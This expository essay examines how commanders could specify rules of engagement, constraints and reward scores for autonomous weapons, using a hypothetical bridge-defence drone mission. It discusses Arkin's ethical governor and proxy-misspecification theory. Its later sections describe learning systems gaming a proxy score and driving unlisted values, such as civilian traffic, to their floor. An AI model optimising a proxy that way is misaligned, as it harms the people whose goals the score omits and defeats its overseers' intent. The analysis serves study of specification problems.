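# Specifying rules of engagement and goals for autonomous weapons when human behaviour is hard to predict

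## The problem of telling an autonomous weapon what to do in advance

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is close to the one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. People control such a weapon mostly through what they do before launch. They set parameters, such as a target type, an area or a time limit, and write constraints, which are conditions an action must meet before the weapon may take it. If the software learns, they also choose the score it is trained to increase. Together, these choices make up the weapon's specification.

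Armed forces have long written orders for events they cannot foresee. They issue rules of engagement, which state when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. They also issue the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Both depend on a human reader with training, common sense and some idea of what the commander would say if asked. In 2015 the strategist Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, asked what happens to such orders when the subordinate is a machine.

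### Four drones and a bridge

In a hypothetical case, a commander has four armed drones and wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from crossing a bridge for the next six hours. She also wants to keep the bridge standing and civilians unharmed. Terrain, a fault or enemy jamming may cut the radio link between the drones and her headquarters at any point. If that happens, the drones will have to rely solely on what her staff loaded before take-off.

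If any mission suits an autonomous weapon, it is probably one like this, with a small area, a definite time limit, and targets as distinctive as tanks. Difficulties that arise here are therefore likely to arise in most other missions too. One is that the commander's goals conflict, since the weapon could most reliably keep tanks off the bridge by destroying it, but could most reliably spare civilians by never firing.

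### Payne's argument

Payne's essay accompanied a longer paper, written with the AI researcher Kareem Ayoub, on how artificial intelligence would shape strategy. Only a few sentences of the essay are relevant here, and they combine four claims that should be judged separately, because some could be true and others false.

Payne allowed that people can guess some of the parameters that should guide or constrain a tactical AI, and that these may be enough to get the performance they want. Payne (2018), in the *Survival* article *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that weapon-guidance systems already make decisions with no human input beyond broad parameters that people set before the engagement. A boundary on the map, a six-hour time limit and a library of tank silhouettes might be enough on a quiet day at the bridge.

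Against this, Payne held that social complexity limits how accurately anyone can predict. He did not spell out the mechanism, but the bridge example suggests one. The situation the drones meet that morning depends on the decisions of enemy drivers, refugees and farmers, which depend on one another and on the drones. If the enemy notices that the drones hold their fire near buses, it will start moving its tanks with buses.

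He also argued that people often discover their goals, and how hard they are willing to fight for them, only as events unfold. "Victory" is no use as an instruction because it doesn't specify how much violence or how many resources the goal justifies. The commander who ordered the bridge kept intact may find in the third hour, with armour massing on the far bank, that she would rather lose the bridge than let the column cross. Her staff would not have known this beforehand because she had never had to decide. Once she has decided, she still has to communicate this preference to the drones in time and in enough detail.

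Payne's remaining claim is that AI systems ordinarily develop unexpected solutions, which satisfy the specification in ways the people who wrote it did not foresee. In 2018 he cited game-playing programs, which make radical and inhuman moves, and thought military systems might do the same. For example, a drone might block the tanks by wrecking an empty civilian lorry on the approach road. That would spare the bridge and injure nobody, but the commander might be delighted or appalled.

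Solving one of these problems would leave the others in place. A commander who knew exactly what she wanted and never changed her mind would still have to deal with unexpected refugees. One who could predict the morning's events perfectly might still misjudge how much she would mind losing the bridge. And a system that searches for its own methods can find an unwelcome one even when events go as planned, if the specification leaves a gap. Payne's short 2015 essay argues by reasoning alone, without experiments or case studies, so each claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

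In the 2018 article, Payne argues that the just-war tradition, whose precepts a machine would probably follow, mixes an ethics that weighs consequences with an ethics of duty to each individual life, and that nobody can apply the mixture consistently. The earlier essay gives the example of a machine that must either sacrifice a friendly soldier or kill two people who are probably civilians. According to the 2018 article, people facing such a conflict between norms often fudge it by acting first and deciding afterwards which norm was appropriate. Whoever writes rules of engagement for a machine has to decide this beforehand.

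Suppose a tank starts across the bridge with a bus twenty metres behind it. A soldier would decide then whether to fire, and an inquiry would argue about it later, but the drones' response will have been set beforehand. If the staff forgot to rank the two wishes, whatever the software does will amount to a ranking nobody chose. Payne's remark that no specification could account for every contingency was about "expert systems", programs that follow hand-written rules. A system that learns might well strike balances from case to case in a way that looks much like fudging. But its training would still have fixed how it strikes them before the event, and the commander might have no way to tell in advance what it would do.

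### Mission command without a human subordinate

Payne compared this with mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, which the British military treats as a philosophy. When it works, the people nearest the action use their own judgement to carry out their superior's intention, and the force can adapt to things nobody planned for. It depends on subordinates having good judgement. Officers have complained for years that satellite links and remote sensors let senior commanders interfere in local decisions. Payne was a little sceptical, because senior commanders have limited attention, and he expected AI to move decisions back to the local level. The decision-maker there would no longer be human, and the commander's intent might not cover everything the machine could do.

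In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal relies on an agent to do something, but the agent may understand the task differently or have other aims. Payne treats autonomous machines as a high-tech version of this problem. A machine can produce unexpected results because its principal specified the intention poorly, or because it developed subordinate goals of its own while trying to fulfil that intention. Among people, social habits keep the gap between intention and result tolerable, if imperfectly, because a subordinate can guess what the boss meant, explain himself, or fear disgrace. Payne expects the gap to grow with machines because they act so fast and reach decisions so differently from people.

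### How rules of engagement are built

Rules of engagement are the closest thing armed forces have to a specification, and writing them is more mechanical than an outsider might expect. Most real sets are secret, but two public documents show how they are written. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for US Army lawyers, reprints unclassified extracts from the American standing rules of 2005. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of rules that any country can choose from.

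Under the American rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force. Both terms also cover force or threats that would impede the mission. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and those present judge it from all the facts they have at the time. Cole and colleagues divide hostile intent into capability and intention, and list behaviour that may indicate it, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range or ignoring a warning. They add that no checklist of indicators can establish hostile intent conclusively.

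Trained people disagree about what "self-defence" and "hostile intent" mean. Gaston (2017) writes that most European states base self-defence in domestic law and tend to interpret it narrowly, which can leave their soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous threats. The paper also reports uncertainty in Afghanistan about the limits of self-defence and hostile intent. With unmanned aircraft, somebody also has to decide whether a drone under fire is a unit defending itself or expendable equipment.

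Declaring a force hostile removes much of the difficulty, because once the proper authority has done so, troops may engage that force without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of intent. The Operational Law Handbook describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement from conduct to status. The commander at the bridge will want such a declaration for enemy armour, since software can probably recognise a tank far more easily than it can work out what the driver means to do. Conduct still matters in some cases, because nobody may attack a crew that is surrendering or is too wounded or sick to fight. Engaging by status also depends on identifying the target correctly, so troops are often required to have positive identification before firing, which means being reasonably certain that the target is one their orders allow.

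Rules for accomplishing the mission supplement self-defence. Cole and colleagues arrange these rules in numbered series. Series 30 covers attacks on military objectives, series 31 the identification of targets, series 50 where units may go, series 57 zones, and series 100 air-to-ground munitions. Some rules contain the word "SPECIFY", which is effectively a parameter that the drafter must fill in with a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. A senior commander can also retain a rule, so that subordinates may use it only with specific approval. The bridge commander, for example, might retain permission to fire at a vehicle already on the span.

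In *From Strategy to Orders*, Vestner (2023) suggests that rules of engagement could be programmed into an AI system as a framework. This would include a geographical zone, a list of authorised tasks, time checks, advance permission or refusal for particular targets, and an instruction to flag anything unexpected.

The two documents differ on whether commanders may do things the rules don't mention. The American standing rules are permissive: commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the right to approve it. Cole and colleagues take the restrictive approach, under which a commander must assume that anything the rules leave out is forbidden, apart from self-defence. The default matters less for a human commander, who can hold off and ask for clarification when in doubt. For a machine with no communications link, the default determines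 what happens in every situation the rules don't list.

Drafters expect their rules to fit badly sometimes, and there is a procedure for changing them. A commander at any level who finds the rules unclear, too restrictive or otherwise unsuitable can send a request up the chain of command with a justification. The Operational Law Handbook gives the example of a mission that earlier planners could not have foreseen. Intermediate headquarters may reject the request. If the right authority approves it, that authority sends back an authorisation, and a further message puts the new rule into effect. Cole and colleagues supply formats for all three messages. In the meantime, commanders may tighten the rules they have received but may never exceed them. The procedure repairs gaps in the rules during an operation, but it requires time and working communications.

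What drafters leave out of the rules matters as much for an autonomous weapon as what they put in. Army lawyers are advised to keep strategy, doctrine, tactics and safety restrictions out of the rules, and to avoid restating the law of war. The rules can be short because soldiers get the rest from the operation order, the commander's intent and exercises in which squads face role players who become steadily more threatening. Soldiers may carry a pocket card, but they will have no chance to read it in a crisis. According to the standing rules, a commander must also weigh the mission, the situation and the higher commander's intent, and the rules can never replace sound judgement.

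Martins (1994) argued that the American way of teaching rules of engagement to soldiers and marines relied too heavily on a "legislative" model of controlling behaviour, in which written rules dominate. A drone has little besides written rules to guide it, unless its training has supplied something like judgement.

Programming the law of war into the weapon would not fill the gap either. Andrew Carswell, a former military lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, observes that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement. Cole and colleagues include an eleven-step checklist for attacks, made up largely of yes-or-no questions that might seem easy to program, but step ten requires judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

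### Why the drones cannot simply ask

One remedy is for the drones to send doubtful cases back to headquarters and wait for an answer. Payne thought this would sometimes be fine, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But he objected that sending messages to a superior distorts information, slows execution and creates a weakness the enemy can exploit. He thought pausing for guidance was a poor strategy against an opponent whose own systems respond quickly and autonomously.

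At the bridge, the argument from speed is weak if somebody is watching the screen, because a drone has time to ask what to do. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so a drone that spots a column five kilometres away has about ten minutes before it arrives. Speed matters more when an air-defence gun has begun to track the drone, or when the column scatters among civilian lorries and all four drones send questions at once. Payne thought the commander had too little attention to spare for constant meddling, and the same limit rules out constant consultation.

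The radio link is the harder problem, because an enemy about to send tanks over a bridge has every reason to jam it first. The link is therefore most likely to fail just when the drones need it. If they get no answer, they can either hold fire and let the tanks cross or carry on under orders that may be hours out of date, and the staff have to choose between these before take-off. The problem is older than drones. The Operational Law Handbook lists guiding commanders who cannot reach higher authority as one purpose of rules of engagement, but those commanders were people who could use their judgement when the rules did not cover a situation.

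### What a soldier would fill in

Suppose the staff write this rule: *engage enemy armoured vehicles attempting to cross the bridge between 06:00 and 12:00*. It specifies a target, a place, a behaviour and a time. A competent sergeant on the river bank with a missile launcher could follow it, largely because he would fill in the following details himself.

- An armoured ambulance with a red cross on its side is not a target, and neither is a bank's armoured van.
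- A tank whose crew have climbed out with their hands up is no longer attempting anything.
- A captured enemy vehicle with his own side's soldiers sitting on it is probably not the enemy.
- "Attempting to cross" includes a tank on the approach ramp. It probably does not include one parked in a village three kilometres back, or one driving away.
- A tank loaded with ammunition may explode, so he should hit it before it reaches the span if he wants the bridge to survive.
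- If a family is sheltering behind the tank, he waits, or looks for another shot.
- The first vehicle may be a scout car, and he should keep enough missiles for the tanks behind it.
- If the enemy starts laying a floating bridge 400 metres downstream, the commander would want to know, and would probably want him to do something about it.
- Noon was an estimate of when relief would arrive. If relief is late and a column is on the ramp at 12:01, he does not pack up.
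- If the radio announces a ceasefire at ten, the rule is dead, although nobody has cancelled it.

These are all ordinary situations, and a patient staff officer could write another rule for each. Some rules, such as the one about ambulances, would be easy to write. Others would need definitions that raise the same problem again, because the officer would have to say how close a family must be before the drone waits, and how long it should wait while more tanks arrive. The last two items differ from the rest because they change the order itself, and the sergeant can handle them only because he knows why the commander wanted the bridge held.

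Human sergeants also make these mistakes. Armies stage encounters with role players because soldiers need practice in recognising hostile intent, and Payne counted freedom from many human biases among the advantages of machines. A tired, frightened soldier may well shoot at an ambulance. It is therefore fair to compare a drone with soldiers as they are. A drone with a good list of instructions might do better than a sergeant in the situations the list covers, but it would fall back on its default in those the list omits.

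## Writing rules of engagement as explicit constraints

The staff officer's list is still prose, and someone has to turn it into conditions that software can evaluate. Weapon designers have done this crudely for decades, and more recently researchers have tried it with the rules of engagement themselves. In every version, people provide input before launch, and the software tests the situation against it and decides whether to fire or hold. The versions differ mainly in how much the software tests explicitly and how much sensor data it treats as correct.

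### Preset parameters in fielded weapons

The oldest method is to describe the target and limit the search. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the United States has restricted its autonomous weapons in both ways. Designers load a library of approved target signatures, and people limit where and for how long the weapon may search. The weapon attacks when it detects a matching signature within those limits, and otherwise keeps searching until its time runs out. Its software does not represent civilians, the law or the commander's purpose.

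The US Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, shows how well explicit constraints can work in the right place. It sat on the ocean floor, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Its location made most of the rules of engagement needed elsewhere unnecessary. There were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly crews knew where the minefields were, so a single acoustic test was enough.

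The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. The crew enters settings that describe a threat, such as anything fast and low that is closing on the ship. Once the crew switches the mode on, the system engages anything that fits the description, while an operator watches and can take back control. CNAS considers this override especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. In 2003, Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft.

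Loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for something to attack, are closest to the bridge case. Israel's Harpy homes on the emissions of air-defence radars, so its description of a target is very short. It cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from the same radar beside a school. The American LOCAAS, designed to hunt mobile missile launchers across 62 square miles, had a richer target library. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials worried that searching a larger area for longer increased the risk of hitting the wrong thing. A data link would have let it request instructions, but would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

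The bridge mission has a much smaller box than that. Software that picks out armour was already in use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American aircraft dropped bombs that each released 40 submunitions. Each submunition could find its own armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon calls that weapon semi-autonomous because a person first chooses the group of vehicles to attack. At the bridge, nobody will have chosen the group beforehand, and farmers also use the road.

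### An ethical governor

A target library cannot express a rule such as "do not attack near a hospital". The best-known attempt to build such rules into a weapon is roboticist Ronald Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), the final report on a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. It describes an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The main component is the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and reviews every lethal action the software proposes.

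The control software can propose lethal responses, which count as ethical here if the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow them. The governor must keep unethical responses from reaching the weapons, so it replaces each with a null response. In the prototype, this meant that the aircraft carried on with its mission.

To sort the responses, the governor uses constraints of two types. A forbidding constraint describes a condition under which the robot must not fire, and an obligating constraint describes one under which the rules of engagement require it to fire. Call these sets F and O. For each possible target the sensors also supply a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty λ (lambda). The staff set a threshold τ (tau) for that certainty before the mission. The lethal responses that survive are then:

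> { ρ : λ ≥ τ, every constraint in F is false, and at least one constraint in O is true }

Long-term memory holds the constraints from the laws of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the constraints from the mission's rules of engagement, which staff load for each operation. Each constraint has a plain-language description alongside its logical formula, so an operator can find out which one stopped a shot.

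The checks run in a fixed order, and only while someone has authorised lethal force, someone has accepted responsibility, and military necessity exists.

1. If the certainty about the target is below the threshold, the robot holds fire. It may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. If any forbidding constraint is true, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason, so that the robot or its commander can replan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
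3. If no obligating constraint is true, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. If the attack has passed so far, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of other damage.

Step 3 reverses the permissive default of the American standing rules, because the governor stops every lethal action that no rule requires. If the staff forget to list a kind of target, the robot will not fire at it. Forgetting a prohibition is more dangerous, because the robot will then fire at anything an obligation happens to cover.

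Step 4 quantifies proportionality. The prototype stored each weapon's probability of destroying the target and a set of damage radii. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance of success and could harm civilians within 20 feet, while a GBU-12 bomb had a 90 per cent chance and could harm them within 2,000 feet. The software started with the most effective weapon, looked for the release point that would cause the least "carnage", and moved to a weaker weapon if the result was still too high.

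A table set the maximum collateral damage allowed at each of five levels of military necessity. It allowed none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The developers called these values purely hypothetical. A fielded system would need real values, which the law of war does not supply.

The developers demonstrated the governor in a simulator, with an unmanned aircraft whose control software proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which triggered a constraint against attacking, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied, and the mission's rules required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor rejected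 every release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, then chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

These runs show that the logic does what its designers intended when its inputs are correct. They provide little evidence about whether the inputs would be correct, because the simulated aircraft identified the soldiers and the convoy with confidence. The developers acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption. Arkin has predicted that future robots may manage it better than people do. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), quotes him describing his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He later told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get little or no feedback, so he could not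 say whether the Defense Department meant to use the design.

### Checking the mission before launch

The governor reviews each shot as it comes up, whereas Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California do most of their checking before the vehicle is deployed. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022) describes their method, which represents a mission as a flow chart of goals, each with constraints. A goal can end in success, in final failure, or because the vehicle detects that it is about to break a constraint, and the planners specify which goal follows each ending. For instance, an underwater vehicle might have to search an area and then take a sample there, while keeping at least 1,000 metres from any ship it detects.

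People check the chart in a rehearsal, where a tester plays the part of the vehicle, enters "succeed", "fail" or "constraint" at each goal, and sees which order comes next. If the chart is reasonably small, the tester can try every path.

Software then checks a version of the mission written in a formal language that defines vehicles, goals, constraints and the relations between them. It can prove that the vehicle is capable of each goal, that no path through the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might achieve the commander's aims. If the mission fails a check, the planners can fix the error before the mission starts.

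This would help with the radio link at the bridge. The staff might add a constraint that a drone must consult headquarters before firing near a civilian. They would then have to choose what happens next and draw an arrow for it. They might still choose badly, but in the rehearsal they would see where the arrow leads when nobody replies.

However, the proofs cover only the chart, and most of the difficulty at the bridge lies outside it. Brutzman and colleagues leave the meaning of each constraint, including the signs that a breach is near, to separate text and diagrams. They assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent breach, and that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities. A proof that no drone will fire near civilians therefore holds only if the drones always detect them. The chart also covers every contingency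 only in the sense that every goal ends in one of three ways. The goal "no armour crosses the bridge" would count as a success even if the enemy's armour crossed on a second, floating bridge 400 metres downstream.

### A design based on the targeting cycle

In 2022 Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, a lawyer and two computer scientists in the Netherlands, proposed a system that would also weigh up which target to attack and how. Their position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, starts from the cycle that military commanders already follow: analyse the goal, analyse possible targets, consider the available weapons, assign them, carry out the attack and assess the result. The design attaches each legal test to the step at which a commander would apply it. They had not built or tested the system.

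The inputs are a description of the situation and the commander's goals, which people express as minimum levels of "values" such as military advantage. Learned modules would list the available decisions, predict their results with probabilities, and score each result for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). To train the scoring, people would label example results with numbers, and a statistical model would extend the pattern to new cases. Explicit rules would then filter the decisions. Three of them come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims:

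- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer similar military advantage, select the one whose attack would cause less harm to civilians.
- **Proportionality:** a decision is legal if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio.
- **Minimisation:** select the option with the lowest IH / MA.

Further filters remove decisions that break a weapons treaty or don't meet the commander's goals. The system would output the remaining decisions ranked by military advantage.

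It is sensible to use neural networks for perception and prediction, where nobody knows how to write the rules, and to keep the legal tests readable, so that an investigator could see which ones a strike had passed or failed. But the tests are only as good as their numerical inputs. Most of the moral judgement would be made in choosing the value of p and labelling the training examples, by people far from the battlefield.

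The formulas also change the law slightly. Suppose one strike would harm one civilian for a military advantage of 2, and another would harm three for an advantage of 10. The minimisation rule picks the second strike because it causes less harm per unit of advantage (0.3 against 0.5). Kwik and colleagues can point out that the law lets commanders reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but it does not tell them to divide harm by advantage. The formula for choosing a target has a more obvious fault because, read literally, it selects the second of any two targets whose advantages differ, whatever the harm. A programmer would probably catch this, but it shows how easily turning a legal rule into code can change its meaning.

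### Three conditions for the bridge

Three of the bridge commander's wishes can be written in the governor's form, for a vehicle *v* at time *t*:

1. **Obliged** to fire if *v* is an enemy armoured vehicle AND *v* is attempting to cross AND *t* is between 06:00 and 12:00.
2. **Forbidden** to fire if a civilian is within the weapon's harm radius of *v*.
3. **Forbidden** to fire if the span is within the weapon's structural damage radius of *v*.

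"Attempting to cross" isn't something a sensor can detect, so the staff replace it with "moving towards the far bank, on the span or within 500 metres of it". The conditions then give these results:

| Vehicle | 1. Obliged? | 2. Civilian near? | 3. Span near? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank, alone, 200 metres short of the span | Yes | No | No | Fire |
| The same tank on the span | Yes | No | Yes | Hold |
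| Enemy armoured ambulance, 200 metres short | Yes | No | No | Fire |
| Civilian tractor towing a disabled enemy tank, 200 metres short | Unclear | Yes, if the driver counts as a civilian | No | Hold, probably |

The second row follows from wanting to keep the bridge standing. Once a tank is on the span, no weapon can meet condition 3, so the tank is safe until it leaves the far side. The commander may accept this, or she may not have realised that her orders imply it.

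Condition 1 is faulty because the ambulance meets it. The vehicle belongs to the enemy, is trying to cross, and is armoured, since armies often build ambulances on the same hull as troop carriers. Condition 2 does not exclude it either, because the medics and the wounded on board are soldiers. The staff can add a fourth condition that forbids firing at any vehicle with a red cross or red crescent, and a thorough set of constraints from the laws of war would already include one. But the drones would have to detect the sign, and mud might cover it or it might not show up on a thermal camera at night. In either case, the drones would miss the sign and fire.

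It is unclear whether the towed tank meets condition 1, because its engine is dead but the tractor is moving it towards the far bank. The tank counts as attempting to cross under the staff's definition, but would not if the definition required it to move under its own power. Condition 2 probably stops the attack in any case, since the driver is within the harm radius. That seems right if a farmer is clearing a wreck from his field, but less right if the enemy is paying farmers to haul damaged tanks to a workshop across the river, or if the crew are still in the turret with a working gun. The word "civilian" in condition 2 does not distinguish these cases. If the drones always hold their fire, the enemy will soon use more tractors to tow tanks across.

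The other methods do not clearly avoid these problems. A target library would probably match both the ambulance and the dead tank, since both look like armour. If the drone recognised an imminent breach, a Naval Postgraduate School flow chart would send it to whatever goal the staff had chosen for that case. The targeting-cycle design handles the tractor better in principle, because it estimates the advantage of destroying this particular tank now, and destroying a wreck brings little advantage. But the learned part of the system would make that estimate, which would be reliable only if the training examples had included similar cases.

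### Why law is hard to follow

*LAWS and the Law* (Kevin Schieman, 2024) suggests that staff who tried to patch all these faults one at a time would not finish soon. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that following law is much harder than it appears, because people do it without noticing how. He identifies three difficulties.

Rules range from the completely concrete, such as a computer instruction to write 0 and move the tape right when the value is 1, to the very general, such as "treat people with respect". Laws mostly fall somewhere between these, and may require, permit or prohibit an action. The governor's constraints can only forbid or oblige, but rules of engagement consist largely of permissions. A declaration that enemy armour is hostile means that troops may fire at it, and Condition 1 had to turn that "may" into "must". A drone that follows Condition 1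 will fire a missile at the scout car at the head of the column, where the sergeant would have waited for the tanks. This is probably the easiest difficulty to fix, since a logic that includes permissions would at least let the staff write down what they mean.

The meanings of words also shift. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule is very restrictive on a strict reading of "reasonable" and very permissive on a lax one, so its effect depends almost entirely on a word whose meaning varies between communities. He has the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people, because he does not quite mean "never" and struggles to state all the exceptions. "Attempting to cross" and "civilian" caused trouble at the bridge for the same reason, although both had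 seemed to be the clear parts of the order.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody can apply one law without considering others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, though the text alone hardly suggests it. Schieman also gives an example similar to the armoured ambulance. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, however, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire at unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be providing medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Both rules can be lawful, yet the purpose of the first counts against the second. A soldier who knows both may hesitate, but a drone with the fourth condition would fire if it found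 no emblem.

Schieman has some sympathy with the objection that drones need only behave as the rules require, without following them in any deeper sense. A system trained on many examples of lawful conduct might manage this without written constraints. But he argues that such a system would learn something that only resembles the law. It might learn not to target civilians, other things being equal, when the real rule is never to target them intentionally, and nobody could be sure by looking inside it which rule it had learned. He adds that trained systems cope badly with cases unlike their training data. That point was stronger when ChatGPT was new, and he allowed that progress might come sooner than anyone expected. The difficulty of telling which rule a system has learned depends less on the state of the technology.

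### The idealised soldier

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the sensible test for an autonomous weapon is whether it would comply with the law at least as well as real people do. He thinks most critics instead compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and does what he intends, although no such soldier exists.

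Heller also argues that the law requires less understanding than critics suppose. A soldier may lawfully attack someone who wears an enemy uniform, whatever that person is thinking, and much of the task is therefore recognising clothes and badges. Surrender depends on a few visible acts, such as raising the hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection for actions such as carrying ammunition to the front line, usually not for his motives.

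In one of his cases, taken from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He accepts that a person would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear. But he argues that a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die would very likely make a mistake in the same situation. On proportionality, he grants that machines will struggle to judge military advantage in complicated settings, but sees no reason to believe that soldiers judge it any better.

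This is a good reply to anyone who would reject the drones because they might shoot at an ambulance. His evidence that machines will be better than soldiers at recognition tasks such as spotting a red cross is weaker. He cites one system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and another that recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither involved muddy vehicles whose crews were trying to hide. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, the drones would mislabel about ten of every 200 vehicles on the approach road.

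People may want robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. In the online survey that Arkin ran for the Army project, 66 per cent of respondents thought they should. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked technology, so the figure is only suggestive. Still, it is striking that most of a group so friendly to robots wanted them to do better than soldiers.

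Heller's reply is less helpful in the tractor case. The law may depend only on what the driver is doing, but hauling a wreck off his field can look the same from the air as returning a tank to the enemy. Condition 1 is also one commander's order, not part of the law of war, so a drone could misread what she wanted without breaking any law. Schieman's worry about shifting meanings therefore still applies to every word that the staff choose themselves.

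Heller also insists that an autonomous weapon doesn't really decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it earlier. If so, we should compare the soldier on the river bank with the staff officer who wrote condition 1 the evening before, and that comparison is less favourable to the machine than Heller intends. The officer is rested, in no danger and able to ask a lawyer, but can't see the tractor, which the soldier can see however tired he is.

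## Whether a short list of measures can stand for the goal

Constraints rule out some actions but usually leave several open, and a system that learns will choose among those according to the score it was trained to increase. Designers often train such a system by reinforcement learning. They write a formula that assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens after each action. The software runs the mission many thousands of times in simulation, while an algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that the total reward tends to rise. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

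The staff at the bridge might give the drones one point for every armoured vehicle they stop and subtract fifty if the bridge collapses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, stresses that such a system's only objective is to maximise this total. If the commander cares about something that doesn't affect the score, it has no effect on what the drones learn. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants.

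Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, reports broad agreement among researchers that machines should not take instructions extremely literally. But a broad goal is hard to write down precisely, so a system will probably optimise a proxy, and he warns that maximising even an almost correct proxy may be disastrous. Constraints are only a partial remedy, because the most promising way he knows to build them into training requires people to specify them fully beforehand, and the trained system still respects them only approximately.

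### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Payne thought that a few guessed parameters might be enough. For a learning system, this amounts to saying that an incomplete score can be good enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when it is not. In the paper's model, a person values L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the robot's score includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot raises its score as far as it can, by whatever route.

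If this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its floor, because if one were still above its floor, the robot could give up some of it to gain more of a listed attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may do no harm if the floor is tolerable.

Suppose the drones have nine units of effort, in flying time and missiles, to divide between stopping vehicles (*a*), keeping the bridge intact (*b*) and keeping civilian traffic moving (*c*). They might protect the bridge by waiting for a clean shot away from the span, and keep traffic moving by checking vehicles so that farmers can get through. The first units of effort on each task usually achieve the most, so let the true value be √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. Traffic was flowing when the staff wrote the score, so they didn't think to include it, and the drones' score is only √*a* + √*b*.

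| | Effort (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Modest shift | 2.5, 4, 2.5 | 3.58 | 5.16 |
| Larger shift | 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Full optimisation | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The score rises with every step down the table. The commander gains from the modest shift, is back where she started after the larger one, and ends up worse off when the drones optimise fully and nobody can use the road. The best possible division, three units each, is worth 5.20, so the modest shift gives her most of the available gain. The formula for the score is the same in all four rows, so whether it helps or harms her depends on how far the drones optimise it.

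Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, if U is the person's utility and C(s) ≤ 0 describes the states *s* that resources allow, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be closed and bounded for every level u. Diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. Second, the minimum value of an attribute missing from the score must be low enough. For any level of utility, however bad, there is a minimum low enough that full optimisation ends below that level. This holds whichever attributes the score includes and however the robot raises it.

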